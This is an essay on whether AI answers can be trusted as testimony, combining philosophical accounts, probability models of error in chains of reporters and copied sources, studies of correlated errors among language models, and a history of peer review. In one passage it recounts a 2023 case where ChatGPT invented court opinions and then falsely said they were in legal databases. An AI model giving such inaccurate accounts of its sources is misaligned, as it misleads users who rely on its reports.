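Lackey's creationist teacher, Stella, can pass on knowledge of evolution without believing in it. If reliable statements are enough, a machine that believes nothing might pass on knowledge too. Lackey does not extend the point to machines, but others have. Christopher Green argues that some beliefs that listeners get from machines are testimony-based, since they have the same content and standing as beliefs from people, and listeners use the same abilities and have the same experience in forming them. Billy Wheeler also applies a reliability theory to machines, but counts them as testifiers only if they can deceive or withhold information when the situation calls for it. Iizuka doubts that ChatGPT can do this, but finds it reasonable to treat some machines as "quasi-testifiers".

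Freiman replies to Green that treating machines as testifiers would credit them with intentions, responsibility and a place in relationships of trust. This follows only if testimony requires those things, which a reliability theorist denies.

Reliability is a bigger problem. An AI answer that restates an expert guideline has some of the support that biologists' approval would give Stella's lessons. An answer from memory has less, and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training will preserve general patterns of wording better than who made a claim or what counts against it. Nikolaj Pedersen argued in a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026) that many true beliefs from AI are not knowledge because they could too easily have been false. His evidence comes from image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after pixel changes that no human would notice.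 It is less clear how often a small change in the wording of a parent's question would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Reporting what others said

Much of what people call testimony is a report of someone else's testimony. In *Mediated Testimony, or the Epistemology of Reporting the Words of Others*, Claveau and Turbide add a mediator to the usual pair of speaker and hearer. The mediator reports to the hearer what the speaker conveyed and supplies cues along with the report. Their examples are journalism, social media and search engines, but the framework also suits AI answers with retrieval quite well. When such an answer reports a guideline, the panel that wrote the guideline is the speaker, the system is the mediator, and a link to the guideline is one of the cues.

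Claveau and Turbide single out two norms, Transparent Relevance and Measured Gatekeeping, which they connect with disputes over social media. For AI answers, transparent relevance would presumably mean that readers can see why the system chose its sources. Measured gatekeeping would mean excluding bad material without excluding too much.

An answer from memory has no particular speaker to report. At the Irvine conference, Ted Mark proposed a way round this, which is to treat the model as reporting what some expert would say. The reader is then justified in believing a claim under four conditions:

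- the expert is an authority on the subject;
- there is an utterance in which the expert asserts the claim;
- the model reliably reports what the expert asserted;
- the reader has good reason to believe that the model reports it reliably.

This would put a real expert back behind the answer. However, a system that takes the age for starting peanut from one page and the amount from another may produce advice that no expert gave, and the advice as a whole would then fail the second condition. A reader who can't tell which expert the model is supposed to be reporting would also find the last condition hard to meet. And the system doesn't have to answer for a misquotation, as a journalist who misquotes the panel does.

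John Greco, speaking at the same conference, doubted that one account would fit everything and concluded that different models may suit different technologies. He described four models, which, as their names suggest, treat an AI system as a tool (External Instrument Model), an agent in its own right (Artificial Agent Model), an extension of its user (Extended Agent Model) or part of a group (Group Agent Model). Using different models seems sensible for distinguishing calculators from chatbots, but a single chatbot may search, quote and compose in one reply, and readers would still need to know which standard applies to each sentence.

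### Five ways to judge an unknown source

Readers have to decide whether to believe AI answers long before philosophers agree on whether those answers are testimony. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) compares reading an AI answer to finding a claim on a random website, and argues that chatbots frustrate all five methods people use to judge such claims. The main example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, without retrieval, so some of these arguments hold up better today than others.

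People often accept a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be such an authority because it has no concern for truth, which makes its output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains that bullshitters are indifferent to the truth, unlike liars, who care enough about it to hide it. According to Magnus, a chatbot models only discourse, so one trained on chess games and chatter about chess might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Researchers have found that a model trained only on Othello games does represent the state of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text mixes such games with everything else, including essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*.

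In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. This part of the argument depends on the limits of older systems. Magnus notes that proper citation takes an ordinary database search, and systems with retrieval can run one. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) say they think retrieval makes a system more convincing without making it know more. But they accept that external mechanisms can constrain what a model produces, so they object mainly to how it works, not how often it is right. With retrieval, a parent can rely on the authority of the guideline panel, provided the system has restated the guideline correctly, but the system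 still has no authority of its own.

Style is another clue to expertise, because people tend to learn a subject and its language together. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. Chatbots break this link, since their training teaches them to write like experts whether or not the content is right, and retrieval doesn't restore it. A newer system may be wrong less often, but its mistakes are as fluent as its correct answers, so style can't help a reader tell them apart.

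A reader can also ask whether a claim is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. One reply stated that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the label itself contradicts. Magnus thinks plausibility can only rule out a chatbot's answers. A plausible claim from a sincere person may be worth believing, but a chatbot gives no warning when it is merely guessing. Retrieval should prevent errors like the one about the names, since a search could find the papers that use the label, several of them by Magnus. The point about guessing holds only if the "probably" in an AI answer is unrelated to how often such answers are right. A weather app has no intentions either, but its 70% chance of rain can be accurate, and researchers can test whether an AI's "probably" is accurate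 too.

Calibration means checking a source on what one already knows, then trusting it on the rest. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. ChatGPT often gave good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic related to the thesis. When Magnus asked about the thesis with no lead-up, ChatGPT replied that it had no information on it. When he asked after questions about inductive risk, it produced several paragraphs, often terrible, which a reader who had checked it on inductive risk would have trusted. A system that looks up the papers is less likely to fail in this way. But companies still change their models between conversations, and answers still vary with the wording of the question, so a reader's own checks go out of date. For the same reasons, Magnus doubts that any single error rate for chatbots would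 mean much. A recent rate for one named system on infant feeding would be more useful, but few parents could measure it themselves.

The last method is sampling, or believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. Retrieval doesn't change that if they all fetch the same page. Magnus also asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources would bother with a chatbot. One good reason is that a chatbot with retrieval can find the guideline for the parent to read. But the parent is then using the chatbot as a search engine, and believes the panel rather than the chatbot.

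Magnus advises people not to trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly, but does not claim to have proved that nobody can ever trust one. Wikipedia faced similar doubts and overcame them partly by adopting policies that made misinformation harder to add. Magnus could not see what the equivalent would be for chatbots. Retrieval with links is at least part of an equivalent, since it gives readers sources to check.

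### What better accuracy would repair

If a chatbot's answers about infant feeding were right as often as a good pediatrician's, and parents had sound reasons to think so, then on the reliability view parents could gain the same knowledge from the chatbot as from the doctor. The chatbot's lack of beliefs would not matter. For Sparrow and Flenady, greater accuracy would not solve the problem, because the chatbot still couldn't take responsibility for what it says. A hospital could solve it by publishing the same answer under its own name and dealing with any complaints.

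The reliability view is more convincing about knowledge. People learn sums from calculators, and several philosophers who deny that models can assert or mean anything accept that people can learn from the models' output. But a parent may want more from a pediatrician than a true belief. If the baby reacts badly, the parent can ask why the advice seemed safe, and the pediatrician owes the parent an explanation. With a more accurate chatbot, fewer parents would need to ask, but there would still be nobody who owed those parents an explanation.

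## What probability theory says about long chains and copied sources

Each retelling between a medical trial and a parent is another chance for a mistake. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), held that testimony gets weaker with every step away from the original witness. He noted that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof, but not a copy of a copy.

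The clergyman George Hooper, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), calculated how much certainty is lost as a report passes from person to person. Suppose someone brings you news of a £1,200 gift, and their word gives you five-sixths of full certainty. The news is worth £1,000 to you. If you hear it instead from a second, equally reliable person who heard it from the first, it is worth five-sixths of £1,000, or about £833. In general, if each of n reporters passes on a share r of the certainty they receive, you are left with rⁿ of full certainty. When r is 100/106, a figure Hooper borrowed from a 6% interest rate, certainty falls to a half by the twelfth reporter.

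### How errors build up along a chain

Hooper's rule is slightly too gloomy for yes-or-no claims, because a second mistake can undo the first. Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies* (1820), calculated the probability by adding one witness at a time. Take a claim with only two versions, such as "early peanut feeding lowers the risk of allergy" and its denial. Each link passes on what it receives with probability r and otherwise reverses it. If yₙ is the probability that the report is right after n links, then one more link gives

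yₙ₊₁ = r·yₙ + (1 − r)(1 − yₙ)

The first term covers a right report that the new link passes on, and the second covers a wrong report that it happens to reverse. Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

yₙ₊₁ − ½ = (2r − 1)(yₙ − ½)

So each link multiplies the report's advantage over a coin toss by 2r − 1. If the original claim is right, y₀ = 1 and

yₙ = (1 + (2r − 1)ⁿ) / 2

With r = 0.95, the probability that the report is right is (1 + 0.9⁵)/2, or about 0.80, after five links, and only 0.56 after 20. Hooper's rule gives 0.77 for five links. A percentage or a dose can be misreported in many ways, and a later error will rarely restore the correct value, so Hooper's rule is nearly exact for such claims.

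Hooper also saw that a reporter is more reliable on any one detail than on a whole story. This matters for qualifications, such as the ages and risk groups in the peanut guideline. Suppose a message has four such details, and each independently has a 95% chance of surviving each link. After five links, any one detail has a 77% chance of surviving, but the chance that all four survive is only 36%.

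An AI system that retrieves sources can shorten the chain. If one link with r = 0.95 connects the trial to the guideline, and the system restates the guideline to the parent, the restatement needs to be correct only about 83% of the time to match the reliability of the five-link chain. A parent who opens the guideline through the system's citation also has a short chain and doesn't depend on the restatement.

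The formula assumes that the original claim is right, that mistakes at each link are equally likely in both directions and independent of one another, and that nobody checks an earlier source. Real chains break all of these assumptions. The peanut advice of 2000 was wrong at the start, so careful copying preserved the mistake. A journalist short of space may drop the words "high-risk" but is unlikely to add them, so such mistakes do not cancel out. One exaggerated press release can mislead every journalist who uses it. But a doctor who doubts a digest can open the guideline, which makes the chain more reliable than the formula suggests. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace called such calculations approximations because the truthfulness of witnesses is hard to judge, but he still preferred a good approximation to clever-sounding argument.

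### What checking removes

Suppose a share e of claims is wrong, somebody checks a share k of all claims, and each check catches a share d of the errors it meets. If the checker corrects every error caught, the share of claims still wrong is

e(1 − kd)

An editor who reads everything (k = 1) and catches 60% of errors reduces a 10% error rate to 4%. A reader with the source open may catch 80%, but if this reader looks up only one claim in 20 (k = 0.05), the error rate falls only to 9.6%. These numbers are illustrative, though experimenters have measured both how many errors referees catch and how often readers open sources.

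If every link in the five-link chain had such an editor, each link's error rate would fall from 5% to 2%, and the final report would be right 91% of the time. The report's accuracy would stay at about 80% with only the occasional reader at each link.

The formula assumes that readers check claims at random. A reader who looks up whatever seems odd will do better, because they will check a larger share of the wrong claims, and k should then be that share. If it were 20%, the reader's error rate would fall to 8.4%. But a parent new to allergies has little sense of what is odd. Adding a second editor helps only if they catch errors the first one missed. An editor who catches 60% of those would reduce the error rate from 4% to 1.6%, but one with the same blind spots as the first would leave it at 4%.

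Even rare checking can work well on a page that many people read. Our occasional reader has a 4% chance of catching any given error (0.05 × 0.8). Among 100 such readers, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. If that person reports the error and the publisher fixes it, later readers benefit. An AI answer composed for one parent usually has one reader, so the chance stays at 4%. The company can still correct a mistake that its system repeats, but only after someone reports it and someone notices that differently worded answers contain the same mistake.

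### When agreement counts

Hooper thought that parallel lines of reporters could make up for the certainty lost along each line. If ten lines had each fallen to half certainty, their agreement would restore 1,023/1,024 of full certainty. His method overstates the value of agreement. Suppose two independent reporters are each right five times out of six. In 36 equally likely cases, both are right in 25, exactly one is right in ten, and both are wrong in one. Hooper counted the 35 cases with at least one reporter right against the one with both wrong. But if the two agree on a yes-or-no question, the ten cases with only one right are impossible, and Laplace's formula gives odds of 25 to 1.

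The same reasoning works for any number of sources. A source that is right about yes-or-no claims 80% of the time is four times as likely to assert a claim when the claim is true as when it is false, so its assertion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. If three independent sources assert the claim, even odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two of them copied the third, they would have agreed with it whether or not it was right, so the odds are only 4 to 1.

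Often the reader does not know whether sources copied. If there is a one-half chance that all three repeat a single source, the odds are

(½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8³) / (½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2³) = 0.656 / 0.104

or about 6.3 to 1. Even a small chance of copying does a lot of damage:

| Chance that all three repeat one source | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
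| One in ten | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| One in two | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| Certain | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Three independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong only eight times in 1,000, so when three sources are unanimously wrong, copying is usually the reason. With ten sources and the same one-half chance of copying, the odds that a unanimous answer is right drop to about 4.5 to 1, because ten independent sources would seldom all agree, and unanimity among them therefore suggests copying.

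These odds assume the claim starts out as likely to be true as false, a condition Laplace stated explicitly. If the odds start at 1 to 99, three independent sources raise them only to about 2 to 3. Laplace also considered witnesses who name the same ticket out of a large number. Their agreement is very convincing, because two liars would be unlikely to pick the same ticket by chance, but it is much less convincing if the witnesses could hear one another. He added that an honest witness who makes a mistake is more likely to name a ticket that resembles the right one. So if two articles give the same wrong figure for the LEAP trial, one probably copied the other, unless the mistake is easy to make.

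Goldman backed the claim that a guru's followers add nothing with the same kind of calculation. Call the guru X, a follower Y and the claim H. Learning that both believe H multiplies the odds on H by two ratios:

- the probability that X believes H if it is true, divided by the probability that X believes it if it is false;
- the probability that Y believes H, given that X does and H is true, divided by the probability that Y believes H, given that X does and H is false.

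A blind follower believes whatever X believes, so the follower's ratio is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence to X's. The same is true if Y adopts only 40% of X's opinions, as long as Y adopts the false ones as readily as the true ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", a description that fits most people who pass on a rumour.

Y can add something without having separate evidence. In Goldman's example, Y listens to X's reasons, thinks of objections that X missed and finds that they fail. The peanut guideline panel did something similar when it graded other people's research. If a panel would endorse 90% of true findings and 30% of false ones, its endorsement would triple the odds that a finding is true, from 4:1 to 12:1.

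The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may assume that one expert's opinion has no bearing on whether another holds it. A novice could then simply count experts. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party, even when they do not influence each other. This seems right, and shared influence is a particular problem for anyone who compares chatbots, since their developers may have trained them on much of the same text.

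### How often language models make the same error

Magnus doubted that asking several chatbots is much better than asking one. Most measurements of shared errors support this doubt, though they mainly use multiple-choice questions and similar tasks with an answer key.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies.

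Correlation between errors reduces what a group's agreement is worth. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

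Newer and more accurate models did no better on this measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of these shared errors, since models that all chose the correct answer would all be marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

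People share errors too, but apparently fewer. By Kohli's measure, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. That comparison favours the humans, because the majority view of 100 annotators also served as the answer key. Forecasting avoids this problem, because forecasts are checked against actual events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

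Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both rates are 10%, two independent models both accept 1% of false claims, and two models with a correlation of 0.5 both accept 5.5%. In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

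Taking a vote can even be worse than asking one good model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a reader could not have known which one. The vote included some weak models, so it might have done better with only the strongest.

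Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. They did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, though, and a reader who sees different answers at least has a warning that some are wrong.

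Asking one model repeatedly gives even less protection. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results in which GPT-4.1, by now an old model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in almost half of those. Across the models tested, though, greater agreement was associated with a somewhat higher chance of being right.

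A parent's question has no list of options, so two chatbots are less likely to give the same wrong answer by chance. But models do share errors in free text. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust and found that 55% of the non-existent modules that models referred to appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% for other kinds of invention.

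Retrieval changes which errors chatbots share. If three of them fetch the same peanut guideline and give the same advice, their agreement is some evidence that they restated the guideline correctly, but less than three independent readers would provide, because the same sentence may have misled all three. Their agreement is no evidence that the panel that wrote the guideline was right.

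## What the archives show about editors, referees and fact-checkers

Historians who have read editors' and referees' letters, minutes and reports found that many editors and referees were mainly looking for problems other than false claims, such as material that would embarrass their institution or cost too much to print. In other systems, checkers focused more on the speaker than on the claim. The formula for what checking removes, however, assumes that the checker is looking for false claims.

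### Grading the people in a chain

A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did. It consists of a text and an isnad, a list of the people who passed the text on. Muhammad died in 632 and the most respected Sunni collections date from the ninth century, so an isnad often has five or more names. According to a well-known report, the scholar Ibn Sirin, who died in about 729, recalled that nobody asked for the isnad until civil war broke out among Muslims. The war gave each side a motive to invent sayings.

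Critics compiled biographical dictionaries of transmitters that recorded when they lived, who taught them, and how honest and accurate they were. To judge an isnad, a critic asked whether each person could have learned the report from the one before, and whether both were trustworthy. Al-Bukhari, who compiled the most famous collection, wanted evidence that each person had met the one before. His younger contemporary Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj was generally satisfied if they had lived at the same time and could have met. Critics also compared what several students reported from the same teacher and gave a low grade to a student whose versions often differed from the others, so they were estimating what Hooper called r for each reporter.

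The isnad gave a report a traceable source, and the dictionaries gave every link something like credentials. The system excluded people with bad memories or bad reputations, and often those who campaigned for sects that the critics considered heretical. Sunni critics exempted the first link, treating all of Muhammad's companions as honest. Women could transmit hadith, and Muhammad's wife Aisha was a major source. But Asma Sayeed, in *Women and the Transmission of Religious Knowledge in Islam* (2013), finds that women rarely transmitted hadith for about two centuries, when scholars came to value legal training and long journeys in search of teachers.

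Someone who invents a saying can also invent its isnad, the list of people said to have passed it on. In 1950 the historian Joseph Schacht argued that people in legal disputes had extended many isnads backwards by attributing their doctrines to earlier and earlier authorities. Harald Motzki later compared the wording of related reports with their isnads and dated some of the reports earlier than Schacht had thought possible. The biographical dictionaries are good evidence of how critics judged transmitters, but they can't settle this dispute because they draw partly on the same reports.

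### The word of a gentleman

In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Steven Shapin argues that seventeenth-century English natural philosophers decided whom to believe largely by the customs of gentlemen. A gentleman lived on his own money, so his peers assumed nobody could pay or frighten him into lying. Calling him a liar could lead to a duel. Servants and tradesmen depended on employers, and most women on husbands or fathers, so their word counted for less.

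Shapin's main example is Robert Boyle, an earl's son famous for his experiments with an air pump. Paid assistants did much of the work at the pump and recorded many of the readings, but Boyle seldom named them. For one late series, Denis Papin carried out most of the experiments and wrote them up, but the book still appeared as Boyle's. Readers could hold Boyle to account because he had a reputation to lose, but he was often not the person who had seen the most.

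This arrangement protects better against lies than against honest mistakes, which did less damage to a gentleman's honour. Shapin may also exaggerate the importance of rank. Barbara Shapiro, in *A Culture of Fact* (2000), argues that investigators took their tests of witnesses largely from the law courts, where status mattered alongside the number of witnesses, their consistency and their opportunity to observe. Shapin's list of the period's maxims for weighing testimony includes several of these tests. Both historians rely heavily on what people wrote about trust, which is better evidence of how those people justified trust than of how they decided whom to believe in a particular case.

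### Oldenburg and the book censors

Boyle was a founding member of the Royal Society of London, whose motto, *nullius in verba*, roughly means "take no man's word for it". The Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, started the *Philosophical Transactions*, now the world's longest-running scientific journal, in 1665. Many scientists believe he invented peer review at the same time, but Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces this belief to a 1971 paper in which the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton misunderstood or misdated some of his letters.

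Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965*, found in the Society's archive that Oldenburg, who ran the journal as a private business, was short of material. He wrote to learned men all over Europe to get something to print, rather than choosing among submissions, and only occasionally mentioned anyone's judgement but his own. Baldwin notes that people sometimes called him the journal's "author". Readers therefore had one identifiable person to blame, but almost no independent checking to rely on. A researcher outside Oldenburg's circle of correspondents probably had little chance of being published.

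Biagioli (2002), in *From Book Censorship to Academic Peer Review*, proposes instead that peer review grew out of book censorship. Printers needed a licence for every book, and the English and French kings allowed their new scientific academies to license their own books. In December 1663 the Royal Society's council ruled that two of its members must read each book and report that it contained "nothing but what is suitable to the design and work of the society". The Paris academy's 1699 statutes barred members from calling themselves academicians on a title page unless the academy had approved the work. Censors were often academicians themselves, and about 40% of the royal censors in Paris in the 1750s belonged to major royal academies.

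On this account, reviewers at first kept out dangerous claims and did not certify good ones. State censors cared about sedition and heresy, but an academy that depended on royal favour could also suffer if it published something stale, weak or fraudulent. Biagioli thinks academies came to care about quality because they feared embarrassment.

Moxham and Fyfe find little sign of this in London. The Society licensed every issue of the *Transactions* until 1708 and about fifty books, often on the word of whoever was presiding, and they know of only one refusal. When Robert Hooke would not cut some speculation from *Micrographia*, his book of observations through the microscope, the council had him add a disclaimer instead. Biagioli relies largely on the rules, while Moxham and Fyfe look at what people did under them, which is stronger evidence for London. The descent from censorship is more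 convincing for Paris, where the academy was part of the state. A licence did not mean that the contents were true in either city.

### Decisions by committee

Oldenburg's successors also edited the journal privately, but outsiders assumed that the Society was responsible for it. In 1751 John Hill, a botanist and actor whom the Society had refused to elect, published a mocking review of its weakest papers. One paper described hunters in Ceylon who waded up to their necks with clay pots over their heads and pulled waterfowl under by the feet. Hill suggested increasingly ridiculous improvements.

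The Society took over the journal in 1752 and gave a committee the decisions on what to publish. Its members met about every six weeks, read abstracts of the papers and were supposed to vote by secret ballot without discussion. The procedure made decisions hard to contest and protected officers from personal attack, since an unhappy author could not hold any one person responsible.

The committee was not very selective. Around 1800 it published about 65% of the papers presented at meetings. Most filtering happened earlier and left fewer records. A paper reached a meeting only if a Fellow (an elected member) "communicated" it, which meant vouching for it. This requirement kept out proposals for perpetual motion machines, but it also excluded work by anyone who did not know a Fellow.

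The Society did not guarantee that what it published was true. From 1752 to 1957, a notice at the front of the journal stated that the Society did not answer "for the certainty of the facts, or propriety of the reasonings", which rested on the author's credit.

### Written reports from referees

In 1830 two Fellows attacked the committee in print. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early computing machines, belonged to a group of reformers who wanted members to have time to read papers properly and to write to authors. Augustus Granville, a physician, argued that 21 people could not judge every branch of an increasingly specialised science. By 1832 the Society required a written report before printing a paper in the *Transactions*.

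The first version of the scheme was more open than most peer review today. The polymath William Whewell proposed that two Fellows should sign a joint report, which the Royal Society would publish. As Baldwin recounts, Whewell and his fellow referee disagreed so strongly about the first paper that they struggled to write anything both would sign. By the Society's own account, another pair agreed in their joint report that Michael Faraday's experiments in electricity were important. But out of politeness the Society published only favourable reports, and within a year it gave up both joint verdicts and publication. Referees' names became confidential, and in 1871 a rejected author complained of "secret members" and "secret judgements".

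Some refereeing took place before 1832. Moxham and Fyfe found five recorded cases between 1780 and 1815 in which the committee had asked for a specialist's opinion. Granville had studied the same minute books, but he believed that every paper was supposed to go to a competent member. The likely explanation is that specialists often gave their opinions aloud, in which case the archives would show little of that checking.

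The surviving reports are a much better guide to what referees were asked to do. They had to decide whether a paper was original and important enough for the *Transactions*, whose long, illustrated articles were costly and brought their authors prestige. Shorter papers could go into a second journal, the *Proceedings*, usually without a referee. In the 1890s, as printing costs soared, the Society asked referees whether authors could shorten their papers or use fewer illustrations. From 1907 it also told them the estimated cost.

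Moxham and Fyfe conclude that the Society's referees and committees were only intermittently concerned with the reliability of research. Their other purposes, which changed over time, were sharing responsibility, protecting the Society's money and awarding prestige. *What was the function of early peer review?*, a short University of St Andrews essay on the same research, reports that nineteenth-century referees did point out logical flaws, factual errors and failures to credit earlier work before publication. But the Society did not claim that a paper was sound because it had passed review.

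Referees could also keep out good work. In 1845 they rejected a paper by John Waterston that anticipated much of James Clerk Maxwell's theory of gases. Lord Rayleigh, the Society's secretary, had it printed in 1892. He thought the case showed that learned societies were a bad outlet for speculative work by unknown authors, because they hesitated to print anything of uncertain value.

A paper's two referees did not always judge it independently. There was usually only one handwritten manuscript, so they read it in turn, and the Royal Society notes that the first referee often sent his report along with it. If the second deferred to the first, his agreement added as little as a follower's agreement with his guru in Goldman's example. Referees also knew about bias. In 1879 Charles Darwin reviewed a paper on the geology of the Scottish Highlands and ended by admitting that his personal interest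 might have led him to overrate it.

### Who did the refereeing

For *Managing the Growth of Peer Review at the Royal Society Journals, 1865-1965*, Fyfe, Squazzoni and colleagues (2020) transcribed the Society's handwritten register of papers for sample years across the century. The sample covered 6,665 manuscripts, 3,716 authors and 1,015 referees. The Society published 90% of the manuscripts. In the late nineteenth century, a paper generally had two referees or none. By about 1930, having at least one referee had become normal, even for the *Proceedings*.

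All but a handful of the referees were Fellows, and the Society elected no women until 1945. At first the referees mostly judged other Fellows, who wrote around two-thirds of the papers. Submissions from outsiders increased fivefold after 1890, while the number of Fellows fell from about 650 in the 1860s to about 450 in the 1930s. By the twentieth century "peer" was no longer quite the right word, since an elite was judging people who could not serve as referees themselves.

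The work also became less evenly spread. The busiest fifth of referees wrote about 37% of the reports in the late nineteenth century and about half in the middle of the twentieth. One Fellow protested in 1950 that any more refereeing would leave no time for real scientific work. From the 1930s, some people also worried that few referees dared to criticise a paper communicated by somebody eminent. A small group of busy people with similar careers is likely to share blind spots, although the register doesn't record which errors they missed.

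It also cannot show whether refereeing made the published papers more accurate. Comparing the *Transactions* of the 1880s, which had referees, with the *Proceedings*, which mostly did not, would not settle the question. The *Transactions* took longer and more ambitious papers, so any difference in accuracy might have nothing to do with the referees. A referee's report and the printed article can together show that an author removed a particular mistake, but someone would have to check the science again to learn how many remained.

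### How refereeing became "peer review"

Most scientific journals did not use referees. Commercial journals such as *Nature* had to fill an issue every week or month, and their editors wanted to decide quickly. In Germany, powerful editors ran the leading journals on their own authority. Baldwin's 2026 book *In Referees We Trust?* finds that institutions which deliberately avoided referees did not seem less reliable to people at the time.

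In 1936 the editor of the American journal *Physical Review* sent Albert Einstein an anonymous report on a paper in which he and Nathan Rosen argued that gravitational waves do not exist. Einstein replied that he had not authorised the editor to show the paper to specialists before printing, and withdrew it. The historian Daniel Kennefick later used the journal's logbook to identify the referee as the physicist Howard Percy Robertson, who had found a real error. Robertson explained the error to Einstein's assistant in person, and the version published in another journal no longer denied that the waves exist. In this case the records do show that a referee made a paper more accurate, though he did it through a conversation after his written report had failed.

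After the Second World War, editors had more papers than they could read. US federal spending on research grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and the editorial board of *Science* soon complained about having to referee hundreds of technical papers. Baldwin argues that workload explains why editors turned to outside referees, but not why people began to regard refereeing as essential to science. Baldwin attributes that change to a political fight over public money.

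In the mid-1970s three members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American research, for grants they considered frivolous, such as those for a middle-school sociology curriculum and a study of stress in rats and monkeys. John Conlan, an Arizona congressman, also accused NSF staff of ignoring referees and choosing whatever projects they liked. He wanted the agency to publish every referee's report in full, with the referee's name. The NSF replied that referees would not be candid without confidentiality.

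At hearings in July 1975, almost every witness defended review by fellow scientists as a vital part of science. One called it "an integral feature of 'the scientific method'". The NSF kept control of its grants and Conlan did not get the referees' names, but the agency agreed to give more weight to referees and set up an audit office to confirm that staff had considered both good and bad reports.

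Refereeing came to be called "peer review" in the same period. The term had described how American doctors assessed one another, and by the 1970s it covered journals and grants as well. Baldwin points out that the word "peer" limits judging to specialists in the same field, whereas any competent person could be a "referee." The new name therefore excludes members of Congress and everyone else who pays for the research.

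The hearings may not fully explain the change. Moxham and Fyfe found that the Royal Society's assistant secretary told librarians in 1957, well before Conlan's attack, that high-class refereeing maintained the quality of its journals. In 1973 a new editor of *Nature* made refereeing standard, partly to answer charges of cronyism. But American influence probably explains the speed of the change elsewhere. In 1989 the British medical journal *The Lancet* was still complaining that Americans asked too much of peer review. Its editors then used more and more referees because they feared losing American authors and readers.

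By the 1990s, "peer-reviewed" was a credential that readers could see on a paper without seeing the review itself. The scientists who praised peer review to Congress had budgets and independence at stake, so their testimony is better evidence of how it gained authority than of whether it deserved that authority. Experiments are needed to judge how well peer review works, and Boudreau, an economist who has reviewed the evidence, does not find it highly ineffective.

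### Footnotes

Footnotes let readers check claims themselves rather than rely on referees. In *The Footnote* (1997), Anthony Grafton finds models for the modern documented history that predate Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century German historian commonly believed to have invented it. He finds them among church historians and collectors of antiquities, and especially in Pierre Bayle's *Historical and Critical Dictionary* of 1697, where short articles sit above enormous notes that quote other writers and expose their mistakes. Ranke disliked cluttering a page with notes, but thought a beginner needed them to win readers' trust.

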